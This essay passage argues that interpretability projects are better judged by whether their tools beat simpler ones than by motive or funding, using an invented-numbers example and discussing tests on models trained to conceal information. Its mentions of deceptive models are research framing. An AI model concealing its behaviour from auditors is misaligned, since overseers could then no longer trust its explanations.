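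Sorting projects by how well their tools work is more reliable than sorting them by why the researchers do the work or who pays them. Motives are hard to verify, and a sincere wish to prevent a catastrophe doesn't make a tool effective. Anthropic's research on induction heads had a safety motive, and it helped produce H3, a language model architecture. Google DeepMind's researchers say they have a lot of freedom and didn't change their strategy to prove their worth to Google. Outsiders can check whether the team's tools beat simpler ones more easily than they can check that claim.

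Funding is easier to check, but it has similar problems. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers applying for grants, like companies seeking good publicity, have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. Safety measures can also run on commercial products, as Anthropic's weapons classifiers do. Karvonen and colleagues, some of them Anthropic staff, did their research through an Anthropic programme but reported that tools Anthropic relies on gave no advantage in their test.

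Suppose, with invented numbers, that charities fund 40 interpretability projects and companies fund 60, and that 12 in each group reduce catastrophic risk. Learning that a charity funded a project raises the chance that it reduces risk from 24% to 30%. Now suppose each project's tool is tested on models that conceal information, and that 80% of the projects that reduce risk pass, along with 10% of the others. Learning that a project passed raises the chance from 24% to about 72%. In this example, a good test is much stronger evidence than the funding source, though funding is still some evidence and can help readers decide which results to check.

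The same project can also serve both purposes. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose building models that keep a permanent record of which internal components led to each decision. An auditor could use the record to check for discrimination, an insurer to estimate the risk of a claim, and a safety researcher to look for signs of deception. They warn that such evidence could become "explanation theater", a convincing story about a model that fails under closer examination.

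An insurer can accept some wrong explanations if the errors average out over thousands of decisions, but a safety researcher may need the right explanation for the one decision that a model conceals. Whether a measurement is valid depends on how people use it, as Wang and colleagues argue for benchmark scores. A company that sells a record of explanations for both purposes should therefore publish separate results for ordinary decisions and for models trained to conceal their behavior. Good results on ordinary decisions would justify using the record for insurance, but would give a safety researcher little reason to trust it.
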